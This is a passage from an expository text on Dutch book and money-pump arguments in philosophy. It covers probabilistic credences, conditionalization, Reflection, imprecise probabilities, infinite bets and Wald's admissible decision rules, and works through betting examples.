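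The best answer is that she has learned how the die landed. Before the roll, she might have ended up with nothing whatever she planned. Now she can be certain of a million, and if she refuses it because of the risk she ran, she is guided by a misfortune that she knows didn't happen. This will persuade anyone who thinks that a person's choices should depend only on what can still happen to her. Someone who cares about the gamble as a whole can reply that the die roll was part of it and that it isn't over until the coin lands. If the risks she has already run shouldn't affect her choice, she will take the million after a good roll, and paying the dollar beforehand is the best she can do. If they should, she can go through with the toss without paying the dollar.

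## Dutch book arguments for probabilistic beliefs and for updating

A Dutch book exploits a person's credences, much as a money pump exploits her preferences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.20 for tickets that together pay exactly $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

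If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, he would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1 the next day.

### The theorem and its converse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a tautology has a credence of 1, and if A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. By the Dutch book theorem, if a person's betting prices violate any of these axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens. The proof gives a recipe for each axiom:

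- Negative credence: she prices a $1 ticket on rain at minus 10 cents. "Selling" it at this price means paying the bookmaker 10 cents to take it, and she owes him another dollar if it rains.
- Tautology: she prices a $1 ticket on "rain or no rain" at 90 cents. He buys it from her, and she is certain to owe him $1.
- Additivity: her credences are 0.5 that the home team will win, 0.3 that it will draw, and 0.7 that it will win or draw. She buys the two separate tickets for 80 cents and sells the combined one for 70. Whenever one of her tickets pays a dollar, she owes a dollar on the combined ticket, so she is 10 cents poorer.

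Avoiding a sure loss is a reason to have probabilistic credences only if having them does avoid it. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that it does for any finite set of bets. If an agent's betting prices obey the probability axioms, each bet has an expected value of zero by her own credences, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so no finite set of these bets can guarantee a loss.

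*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits de Finetti with a geometrical proof of both results. Rain is the point (1, 0), because "rain" is then true and "no rain" false, and dry weather is (0, 1). Probabilistic credences are the points on the straight line between them. The woman's credences, (0.6, 0.6), lie off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The difference, (0.1, 0.1), gives the bets that guarantee her a loss. She buys a 10-cent ticket on rain and a 10-cent ticket on no rain for 12 cents in total, and one of them will pay 10. If her credences were on the line, no set of bets could lose in both states, because a loss in one would require a gain in the other.

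### Czech books

The bookmaker could also have bought the tickets on rain and no rain from her. She would then have taken his $1.20, paid out $1 and made a sure gain of 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to violate them.

Hájek's solution is to assume that people accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then also sell both tickets for 60 cents each, because each is worth only 50 cents to her. She makes the same 20 cents, so people with probabilistic credences can also make sure gains, but only people who violate the axioms are vulnerable to sure losses.

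### Do credences set prices?

The theorem is about prices, so the argument also needs a link between prices and credences. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that buying a bet can make the proposition being bet on false. Someone may be nearly certain that she won't buy any tickets today, but she shouldn't pay much for a ticket that pays out only if she buys none, because buying it would make it worthless.

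A person's best price can also differ from her best belief when she knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems to fit her evidence, but a price of 50 cents is certain to be wrong, and a bookmaker who has worked out which it is can exploit it. If she has to name a price, she may do better with $0 or $1, since either might be right.

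The link between credences and betting prices also presupposes something close to expected utility theory. On Buchak's theory, with the risk function r(p) = p², someone whose credence in rain is 0.5 will pay at most 25 cents for the $1 ticket and sell it for at least 75 cents. Neither price matches her credence, even though her credences are probabilistic.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues that no version of the link makes the whole argument work. Its example is Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Suppose he buys a £100 bet on "astrophysicist and activist" for £50 and sells a £100 bet on "astrophysicist" for £40. He loses at least £10, because the bet he bought pays only if the one he sold does too.

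He could have these credences without making the bets, since betting is only one of the many effects credences have. If credences only make the bets very likely, a sure loss can be very unlikely. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Her credences add up to less than 1, but she is sure to lose only if she makes all 1,000 bets. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of leading to its bet, she will make all of them about once in 23,000 times.

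Perhaps Joachim's credences are linked to the bets in that he ought to make them, or at least may. But if the argument succeeds, his credences are irrational and he ought to correct them instead of betting on them, which contradicts the argument's own premise. A weaker premise is that each credence gives him *some* reason to bet. But believing that a car is two years old is some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles is some reason to sell it for £500. Someone who did both would lose £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with having both beliefs.

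A defender has a fairly good answer to the charge of self-defeat. If Joachim's credences were rational, he would be permitted to act on them. Acting on them loses him £10 for certain, which is not rationally permitted, so his credences aren't rational. This argument doesn't imply that he should bet on credences he ought to correct, but it does assume that if he may make each bet separately, he may make both.

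### The package principle

This assumption is a version of the package principle, according to which the right price for two bets together is the sum of their separate prices. Henry Kyburg questioned it in 1978, and Frederic Schick's 1986 article on money pumps made the objection prominent.

Sometimes the principle fails for ordinary reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for a chance to buy a magazine, but not $4 on both, because he might then have to walk home. De Finetti tried to avoid such cases by keeping the stakes small, though Ramsey had already noted that people may not bother about trivial amounts. Another solution is to have the bets pay out in utility instead of money.

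Schick's objection is harder to avoid. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can say she would pay 60 cents for either ticket but only $1 for both, because she sees that together they pay exactly $1. Once she has the rain ticket, she will pay only 40 cents for the other. She then never suffers a sure loss, although her credences still violate the axioms.

But if a dollar is always worth the same to her, owning the rain ticket shouldn't make the other ticket less valuable. It still gives her an extra dollar if the day stays dry and nothing otherwise, and her credence in dry weather is still 0.6, so it is hard to see how she can justify the lower price. She could reply that this reasoning assumes tickets can be valued separately and the values added, which is very close to the additivity axiom itself. Brad Armendt, who examines the argument's presuppositions in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and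 Utility Theory* (1993), thinks the assumption is generally reasonable. Even if he is right, it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that credences should add up.

### Loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders say the argument was never about losing money. Ramsey's main complaint was that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone described the options to her. The woman in the example values the two tickets at $1.20 when she considers them separately, and at $1 when she considers what they pay together. On this view, the bookmaker only illustrates the conflict, so it doesn't matter whether he exists or whether she would bet. Armendt calls this defect divided-mind inconsistency.

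Some violations don't fit this description. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain that it is true. If the axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical or mathematical truth, she violates them, but she need not value any option in two ways.

Other philosophers have tried to remove choice from the argument. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identify a credence with the odds a person regards as fair, so someone who violates the axioms regards bets as fair that can't all be fair. But the person with the puzzling formula has a credence of 0.5 and knows that 50 cents isn't a fair price. Christensen (1996) avoids this problem by saying only that her credences *sanction* the bets as fair, whether or not she thinks about bets. He later limited the claim to "simple agents" who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argues that if violating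 the axioms is a defect in a simple agent's beliefs, it is a defect in anyone's.

Patrick Maher (1997) rejects all these versions in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments*. For example, Howson and Urbach define a fair bet as one that gives neither side an advantage, and Maher argues that they can't explain "advantage" without bringing back preference and utility. Christensen's simple agents have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a simple agent's beliefs and preferences together sanction the losing bets, so we can't conclude that the beliefs are defective in someone with different preferences.

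Maher recommends relying on a representation theorem instead. This is not much help if Meacham and Weisberg are right that such theorems don't show what a person's actual credences should be. Even if Maher's criticism is right, someone who violates the axioms and also values bets by their expected payoffs has valuations that conflict with one another. This leaves open why rationality should tie credences to valuations at all. Accuracy arguments avoid that question by comparing credences with the truth instead of with prices.

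### Exploiting a plan to change one's mind

The axioms apply to credences at a single time. Under conditionalization, a rule for updating credences, a person who learns E should replace her credence in H with her earlier credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose a football fan will hear tonight whether her team's captain is fit to play tomorrow. Her credence that he is fit is 0.5, and her credence that the team will win, given that he is fit, is 0.6. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.5 in a win if she hears that he is fit. David Lewis devised a method for exploiting such a plan, and Paul Teller published the method in 1973.

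This afternoon, she pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins, with a refund if the captain is unfit. She also pays 5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if he is fit. Tonight, if he is fit, the bookmaker offers her 50 cents for the first ticket. She sells because she then considers that price fair.

| | Captain unfit | Captain fit, team wins | Captain fit, team doesn't win |
|---|---|---|---|
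| Ticket on a win | $0 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on the captain | −$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Selling back the ticket on a win | no sale | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

She could get the same result without a refund by using two ordinary 30-cent tickets. One pays $1 if the captain is fit and the team wins, and the other pays 60 cents if he is unfit. So the argument needs the package principle too.

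The sure loss is the gap between her planned credence and the one conditionalization requires, times the probability of E. Here that is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the planned credence is too high, the bookmaker reverses the bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent should move to 0.5 but plans to move to 0.6, and the probability of E is 1/5, so she loses 2 cents.

A fan who looks ahead can see that the three bets together lose money, and refuse to start. But the bookmaker can still take money from her because she looks ahead, as the exploiter did in the pump for Independence. Suppose she already owns the ticket that pays $1 if the captain is fit and the team wins, which is worth 30 cents to her. The bookmaker says that if the captain is fit, he will offer her 51 cents for it. She knows that she would accept, since the ticket would then be worth only 50 cents to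 her. Letting him make the offer therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 51 = 25.5 cents, which is less than 30 cents, so she will pay him 4 cents now not to make it. She could avoid this by resolving to refuse the 51 cents. But if she kept the ticket because of what it was worth to her this afternoon, she would be betting as if her credence in a win were 0.6, as conditionalization requires.

### What the argument assumes about evidence

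Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know her plan in advance. If she has no plan and finds tonight that her credence in a win is 0.5, he couldn't have known this afternoon whether to buy or sell. So the argument at most rules out planning to depart from conditionalization, and leaves open departing from it without a plan. People who never plan how to respond to evidence can't be exploited by this Dutch book, though that doesn't seem to make them more rational.

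Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no strategy of this kind guarantees a loss for someone who plans to conditionalize. Suppose the fan's credence in a win is 0.6 given that the captain is fit and 0.2 given that he is unfit. Her present credence in a win is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the average of the credences she expects to have. Any bet that will be fair by her credences tonight is also fair by her expectations this afternoon, so the series has an expected value of zero.

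Sometimes experience changes a credence without making anything certain. If she glimpses the captain jogging in the distance, her credence that he is fit might rise to 0.8. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, her conditional credences stay the same, so her credence in a win becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Armendt constructed a book against people who plan to use a conflicting rule, and Skyrms's converse also covers Jeffrey's rule.

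All these results depend on assumptions about what a person might learn, as J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*. The standard argument for conditionalization assumes that her possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and that she will learn which. The fan's possible evidence forms a partition because the captain is either fit or unfit.

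Without a partition, conditionalizing can itself lead to a sure loss. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the captain, the goalkeeper and the striker is injured, and thinks each equally likely. A friend who knows which will name one of the other two who is fit. Her possible evidence is "the goalkeeper is fit" or "the striker is fit", and both may be true. If she conditionalizes on either, her credence that the captain is injured rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore buy a $1 ticket on the captain's injury from her for 33 cents and sell it back to her for 50. She should instead conditionalize on the fact that her friend *named* the goalkeeper. If he chooses at random when both are fit, her credence stays at 1/3. (This is the Monty Hall problem with footballers instead of doors.)

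The usual formula also fails when E has probability zero, because it requires dividing by P(E). This happens when someone learns the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as temperature. Michael Rescorla has proved a Dutch book theorem and a converse for such cases, using Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability. In the learning situations he considers, Kolmogorov's version of conditionalization is the only rule that avoids a sure loss.

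### Should we trust our future selves?

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same method to defend a principle he called Reflection. It requires that a person's credence in H, given that she will later have a credence of r in H, is r. For example, if she is certain that by tomorrow evening she will be 90% confident of rain, she should be 90% confident of it now.

The Dutch book against people who violate Reflection is Lewis's, except that E is now a claim about the person's own future credence. Suppose that this afternoon the fan's credence in a win is 0.6, conditional on her credence tonight being 0.5. The bookmaker can sell her the refundable ticket for 60 cents and, if her credence tonight is 0.5, buy it back for 50. A small bet on what her credence will be replaces the bet on the captain.

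*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains that, for someone who expects to learn which member of a partition is true, planning to satisfy Reflection amounts to planning to conditionalize. But Reflection also applies when credences change for reasons other than learning. In an example by William Talbott, a woman had spaghetti last night, and her credence that she did is 0.99. She eats it about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this dinner, so her credence will be 0.1. By Reflection, her credence now, given that it will be 0.1 in a year, should be 0.1. This is absurd, because she remembers the spaghetti. Yet if she is certain that she will forget, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket today that pays $1 if she had spaghetti, charge her 99 cents, and buy it back next year for 10 cents, so she is sure to lose 89 cents.

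Christopher Hitchcock replies that this book works only because the bookmaker remembers something she has forgotten. If she remembered buying the ticket, she could work out what she used to believe. But Christensen describes a case in which nobody forgets anything. A man has taken a drug whose only effect will be to make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. Being certain that he will believe this gives him no reason to believe it now.

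Christensen concludes that a book made at two different times need not reveal any inconsistency. He compares it with a book against two people. If one has a credence of 0.6 in rain and the other 0.5, a bookmaker can sell the first a ticket for 60 cents and buy the same ticket from the second for 50. Together they are certain to lose 10 cents, but nobody thinks this makes either of them irrational. Similarly, the man before the drug and the man after it simply disagree. But this reasoning would also excuse the fan, who could say that she disagrees with the person she will be tonight.

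Rachael Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, tries to keep the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection. On her view, the Dutch book against the fan reveals incoherence, whereas the one against the man on the drug reveals only self-doubt. The fan trusts how she will be thinking tonight, but her current credence of 0.6 in a win if the captain is fit conflicts with her plan to have a credence of 0.5 on learning that he is. The man correctly expects his judgement to fail. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence.

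This verdict seems right in both cases, but it is harder to state a general test that gives it. Anna Mahtani proposed in 2014 that a book reveals incoherence only if the bets would lose however we interpreted the claims involved. The bets on rain and no rain pass this test because they would lose money whatever "rain" meant, but the book against Reflection does not, because its loss depends on what "my credence" means. Joel Pust objected in 2021 that Mahtani's account fails to support some very plausible requirements of coherence. For instance, someone who is confident that a ball is red all over and also that it is green all over seems incoherent, but a bookmaker's profit from her depends on what "red" and "green" mean.

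## Betting arguments with imprecise beliefs or infinitely many bets

The standard Dutch book argument assumes that a person has a single price at which she will buy or sell each ticket. Sometimes this seems too much to ask. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example in which a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific to support one.

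Many philosophers and statisticians would represent this state of mind by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. One member might give toothpaste a credence of 0.1 and another 0.8, with the others covering every number in between. When the person learns something, each member conditionalizes on it. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a credence of 1/3, but their credences in black range from 0 to 2/3, so someone who avoids betting on black need not be contradicting herself.

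### Avoiding sure loss

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley allows a person's highest buying price for a bet to be lower than her lowest selling price. If her credence in toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, she might pay up to 10 cents for a $1 ticket on toothpaste and sell one for 80 cents or more, but neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

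Walley's basic requirement is that she avoid sure loss, meaning that no finite set of bets she is willing to make is certain to lose money. She meets it if and only if at least one probability function gives every ticket an expected value no lower than her buying price and no higher than her selling price. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for one on no rain fails, because no probability function gives both a probability of at least 0.6. Walley also has a stronger requirement, which he calls coherence. For example, if she would pay 30 cents for a ticket on a win and 30 cents for one on a draw, she should be willing to pay at least 60 cents for a ticket on "win or draw".

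Both requirements allow a wide gap between her buying and selling prices, so she can avoid a sure loss without having precise credences. Elga's argument is about a sure gain that she might turn down.

### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines offering an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. The agent knows about both in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't change her mind about H between the bets. Let p be a credence in H.

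| | H is true | H is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Someone with a precise credence p will take at least one bet, because A is favorable when p is below 0.6 and B is favorable when p is above 0.4. But if her credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems she may refuse each of them. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although taking both would have earned her $5 for certain.

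Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, and concludes that rationality requires precise credences. He admits he has no further argument for his premise.

Whether she may refuse both depends on how she should choose when the committee disagrees. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares several rules, including these:

- Worst case (also called Γ-maximin): choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
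- E-admissibility: an option is permissible if at least one member of the committee ranks it first, ties included.
- Maximality: an option is permissible unless some single alternative is better according to every member.

Maximality permits more than E-admissibility does. Suppose she can have $10 if H is true, $10 if H is false, or a sure $4. According to every member of her set, at least one of the gambles is worth $5 or more, so E-admissibility forbids taking the sure $4. Maximality permits it, because neither gamble is better than the sure $4 according to every member. The first gamble is worth only $1 when the probability of H is 0.1, and the second is worth only $2 when it is 0.8.

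In Elga's case, the rules give these verdicts:

| | One bet offered alone | All four combinations offered at once | Two offers in a row, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Take both | Take both |
| E-admissibility | Either | Anything but "neither" | May refuse both |
| Maximality | Either | Anything but "neither" | May refuse both |

Chandler points out that the value of accepting A depends on what she will do about B. Suppose she follows the worst-case rule. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose worst case is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A alone could be worth −$5 and both together are worth $5. So she accepts both and gets $5. Chandler proves that someone who follows this rule never refuses both bets, whatever the range of her credence, provided she is certain she will stay rational, keep the same credences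 and remember her first choice.

Foresight doesn't help with the other two rules. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will take B, whether or not she accepts A. For the committee member whose p is 0.8, accepting A is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = $0 and refusing it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = $5, so she may refuse A. When B is offered, it is worth −$7.50 for the member whose p is 0.1, so she may refuse B as well.

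### Making the choices fit together

A defender of the permissive rules could say that refusing A commits the agent to accepting B, perhaps because refusing A narrows her credence to between 0.6 and 0.8. Elga objects that, on this view, someone unsure about rain would have to become confident of it when she puts on a poncho, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

Or perhaps her credence stays the same, but she must follow a plan to accept B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and now considers B, and in another she is offered only B. Her choices have the same consequences in both situations, so he thinks rationality must require the same of her. He finds a basic rule against breaking plans no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors. He raises a similar objection to the idea that refusing each bet is rational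 but refusing both is not.

These objections rely on something like Decision-Tree Separability, and the replies resemble those about the woman with two job offers. Every member of the committee prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so someone who rules out plans that were worse at the start than another available plan will accept B after refusing A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

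But being able to choose sensibly isn't quite enough to answer Elga. If Sally is merely permitted to follow her plan, she is also permitted to refuse both bets, which Elga finds absurd. If she is required to follow it, her defender has to explain why a bet she can no longer make should matter to her.

The debate matters in practice because some people argue that we know too little about all the effects of our actions for an impartial altruist to be justified in preferring any action to any other. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Elga's paper sets this argument aside because it relies on imprecise credences. That may be premature, because Elga allows that the same evidence could permit several precise credences. If some of them favor one action and some favor another, picking one of these credences will give the altruist a preference but little justification for it.

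### When learning widens the set

Suppose a friend looks into the stranger's bag. He takes a fair coin and paints over both sides so that nobody else can tell which is heads. He then writes whichever is true, "toothpaste" or "no toothpaste", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "toothpaste" facing up. The philosopher Roger White published an example of this kind in 2010.

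The coin must have landed heads if the next object is toothpaste, and tails otherwise. So the woman's credence in heads now equals her credence in toothpaste, which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If she had seen "no toothpaste", her credence in heads would run from 0.2 to 0.9. Before she looked, it was exactly 0.5. This widening is called dilation, and here it happens whatever she sees.

Dilation can lead to a sure loss. Before the toss, she pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. After she has seen the coin, the ticket's lowest expected value is 10 or 20 cents, so on the worst-case rule she sells it for 25 cents, losing 25 cents however the coin landed. E-admissibility and maximality permit her to sell but don't require it, so a series of permissible choices can still guarantee a loss.

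Looking ahead doesn't protect her if she follows the worst-case rule. Suppose she owns the ticket and knows that her friend will show her the coin and then offer her 25 cents for the ticket. She will pay him 20 cents not to show her the coin, because if she doesn't see it, she keeps a ticket worth 50 cents. So the rule that gave a sensible answer to Elga's bets can lead her to pay to avoid free information. Chandler notes that Teddy Seidenfeld has criticized the rule for making free information seem bad.

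White's own objection was that dilation violates Reflection. If she knows that her credence in heads will soon be imprecise, it seems it should be imprecise already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that each member of the committee satisfies Reflection. For example, the member whose credence in toothpaste is 0.8 will have a credence in heads of 0.8 after seeing "toothpaste" and 0.2 after seeing "no toothpaste", which averages 0.5. The members disagree about what each word would indicate, which the range of numbers doesn't show. This makes dilation look reasonable as a change of belief, but she still needs a better rule for acting on the resulting beliefs.

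### A lottery over all the numbers

The books so far use finitely many bets. De Finetti considered a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, each equally likely to win. If a person gave every ticket the same positive credence, however small, the credences for enough tickets would add up to more than 1. So she gives each ticket a credence of zero, although she is certain that one will win. A bet that pays $1 if a particular ticket wins seems worthless to her, so she is willing to give it away. If she gives away such a bet on every ticket, she is certain to lose $1.

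Her credences satisfy the usual axioms, which require additivity only for finitely many propositions. But they violate countable additivity, which extends the requirement to an infinite list of propositions. If no two propositions on the list can both be true, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of their credences. Here the sum is 0, whereas she is certain that some ticket will win.

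She can't avoid the problem by giving each ticket an infinitesimal credence. In an example from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), God picks one of infinitely many planets at random, and Satan offers the archangel Gabriel a bet on each planet. In the bet on planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks that planet and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ. Each bet looks favorable to him because he is almost certain to win a non-infinitesimal amount. But if he accepts them all, he is sure to pay $2 on one bet, and his winnings on the rest add up to less than $1.

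Countable additivity would rule out these credences, but it also rules out a fair lottery over the natural numbers. If her credences in the tickets add up to 1, then for some number N she must be at least 99% confident that the winner is among the first N tickets. This is a strong opinion to require of someone with no reason to favor any ticket. De Finetti accepted fair lotteries of this kind and required only finite additivity.

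### Certain to become certain

Credences that are only finitely additive have another strange consequence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how a number is picked. If the coin lands heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it lands tails, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery. A woman who doesn't know how the coin landed sees the number 7. Its probability was 1/128 given heads and zero given tails, so she becomes certain that the coin landed heads. Any other number would have made her certain too. So even before she sees the number, when her credence in heads is 1/2, she knows that she will become certain of heads.

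A bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands tails, show her the number, and then take the ticket back for nothing. She loses 50 cents after only two trades, so the loss doesn't depend on making infinitely many bets, although there are infinitely many things she might learn.

Her credences are not conglomerable. Credences are conglomerable with respect to a partition if, whenever a person's credence in H given each member of the partition lies between two numbers, her overall credence in H does too. In 1984 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved that credences that are finitely but not countably additive always fail this condition for some countable partition, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

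Countable additivity doesn't remove the problem for uncountable partitions. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board, and R is a vertical strip that takes up a third of it. R contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can pair each line with a different point. These pairs form a partition of the board. If a woman learns which pair the dart hit, she will presumably be nearly certain that it hit the line rather than the point, and so that it hit R. She knows in advance that this will happen whichever pair the dart hits, yet her credence in R is only 1/3. Arntzenius and colleagues use a similar construction to make a Dutch book. A defender of countable additivity can question the conditional credences, because each pair has probability zero and the usual formula for them doesn't apply.

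### Do infinite books prove too much?

If a sure loss from infinitely many bets shows that someone is irrational, it seems to count against some apparently reasonable people. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed a book against anyone with unbounded utilities. Suppose a woman's utility is linear in money without limit, and someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. She can make these bets, and infinitely many more that follow the same pattern:

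| | Loses | Wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | $10 if it is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | $22 if it is on toss 3 | $45 if it is on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, but she loses $1 overall however the coin lands. If the first tails is on toss 3, for example, she wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. She also loses $1 if tails never comes.

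Her credences are countably additive, so the book works only because the stakes grow without limit. Someone who already thinks that utilities should be bounded may welcome this result. Arntzenius and colleagues instead conclude that a Dutch book doesn't show irrationality if it needs infinitely many bets, so such books are no objection to unbounded utilities or to de Finetti's lottery.

They support this with the story of Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many others, taking this one won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking this one gives her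 more apple. So taking each piece dominates refusing it, but if she takes them all, she is expelled.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve can reject Satan's advice if she has to decide about all the pieces at once. If there were finitely many combinations of pieces, one of them would be best, and it would include every piece that was worth taking whatever else she took. But there are infinitely many, so there needn't be a best one.

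Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she should take every piece if she decides about them one after another, can't bind herself to a plan, and knows that her choices won't influence later ones. In their view, she is then perfectly rational and ends up worse off only because she can't bind herself.

This defence is hard to confine to infinite cases. The professor with circular preferences could also have kept her contract for free if she had been able to bind herself to refuse every swap. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should not excuse a decision rule because it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves, and that accepting this excuse has surprising implications for other debates. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines possible solutions to the infinite cases and concludes that if they fail, these cases discredit money-pump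 arguments, since Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

A defender of countable additivity could try to distinguish the two Dutch books by allowing infinitely many bets only if there is a limit to how much money can change hands in total. This allows the book against de Finetti's lottery, in which only $1 ever changes hands, and excludes McGee's. With countably additive credences, the expected value of such a set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so no such set of favorable bets can guarantee a loss. In McGee's case, the separate expected values add up to a positive number, although the whole package is worth −$1. But someone who rejects countable additivity may also doubt that the value of infinitely many bets is the sum of their separate values, even when the money that can change hands is limited.

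### Gustafsson's answer

*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an infinite pump against someone who simply prefers more money to less. She starts with A, and an exploiter offers her a little money, then a little more, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she has to return it all and pay a fee. Each offer is an improvement, so it seems she should accept them all and end up with A less the fee.

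Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require this. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that she would accept all the others, so she would do better to keep A. If she also avoids choices that might rationally lead to a worse result than the alternative, rationality can't even permit it.

She also shouldn't always take the first chance to leave. The exploiter could begin by offering to go away for slightly less than the fee, and if she accepted, she would pay him for nothing. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse to pay and then walk away with A. If she accepted some offers and then stopped, her stopping point would be arbitrary, and any reason for stopping there wouldn't convince her when she reached it.

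So she turns down free money, but Gustafsson points out that she can't avoid missing a sure gain here, since wherever she stops she could have had more. He therefore treats only exploitation, rather than missing a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality.

This distinction protects money-pump arguments but leaves Elga's argument without support, because someone who refuses both of his bets misses a sure $5 but loses no money. Elga could reply that his case involves only two bets, so she could easily have gained the $5 by accepting both, whereas nobody could avoid missing the gain in Gustafsson's case. This reply seems fair, but Elga would then need a separate reason to think that missing an avoidable gain is irrational when each refusal is permissible on its own.

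## Complete class theorems, accuracy dominance and Cox's theorem

Elga's argument for precise credences rests on the premise that a perfectly rational agent never passes up a sure gain. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions on a similar premise, without a bookmaker or a sequence of offers. He compared decision rules state by state and rejected any that were dominated.

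### Loss, risk and admissible rules

Suppose a doctor knows her patient has either fever A or fever B. Each fever has its own drug, and a weaker drug works on both. Wald measured how bad each result is with a number called its loss. Say the loss is 1 for the right drug, 5 for the wrong drug and 4 for the weak drug.

A decision rule fixes what to do after each possible observation. Its risk in a state is its average loss if that state is the actual one. If a blood test names the right fever 80% of the time, following the test has a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, whichever fever the patient has. Without the test, the doctor can pick a drug or let a coin pick one:

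| Rule | Risk if fever A | Risk if fever B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for A | 1 | 5 |
| Drug for B | 5 | 1 |
| Weak drug | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the drugs for A and B | 3 | 3 |

The coin toss dominates the weak drug. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, so every rule in the table except the weak drug is admissible.

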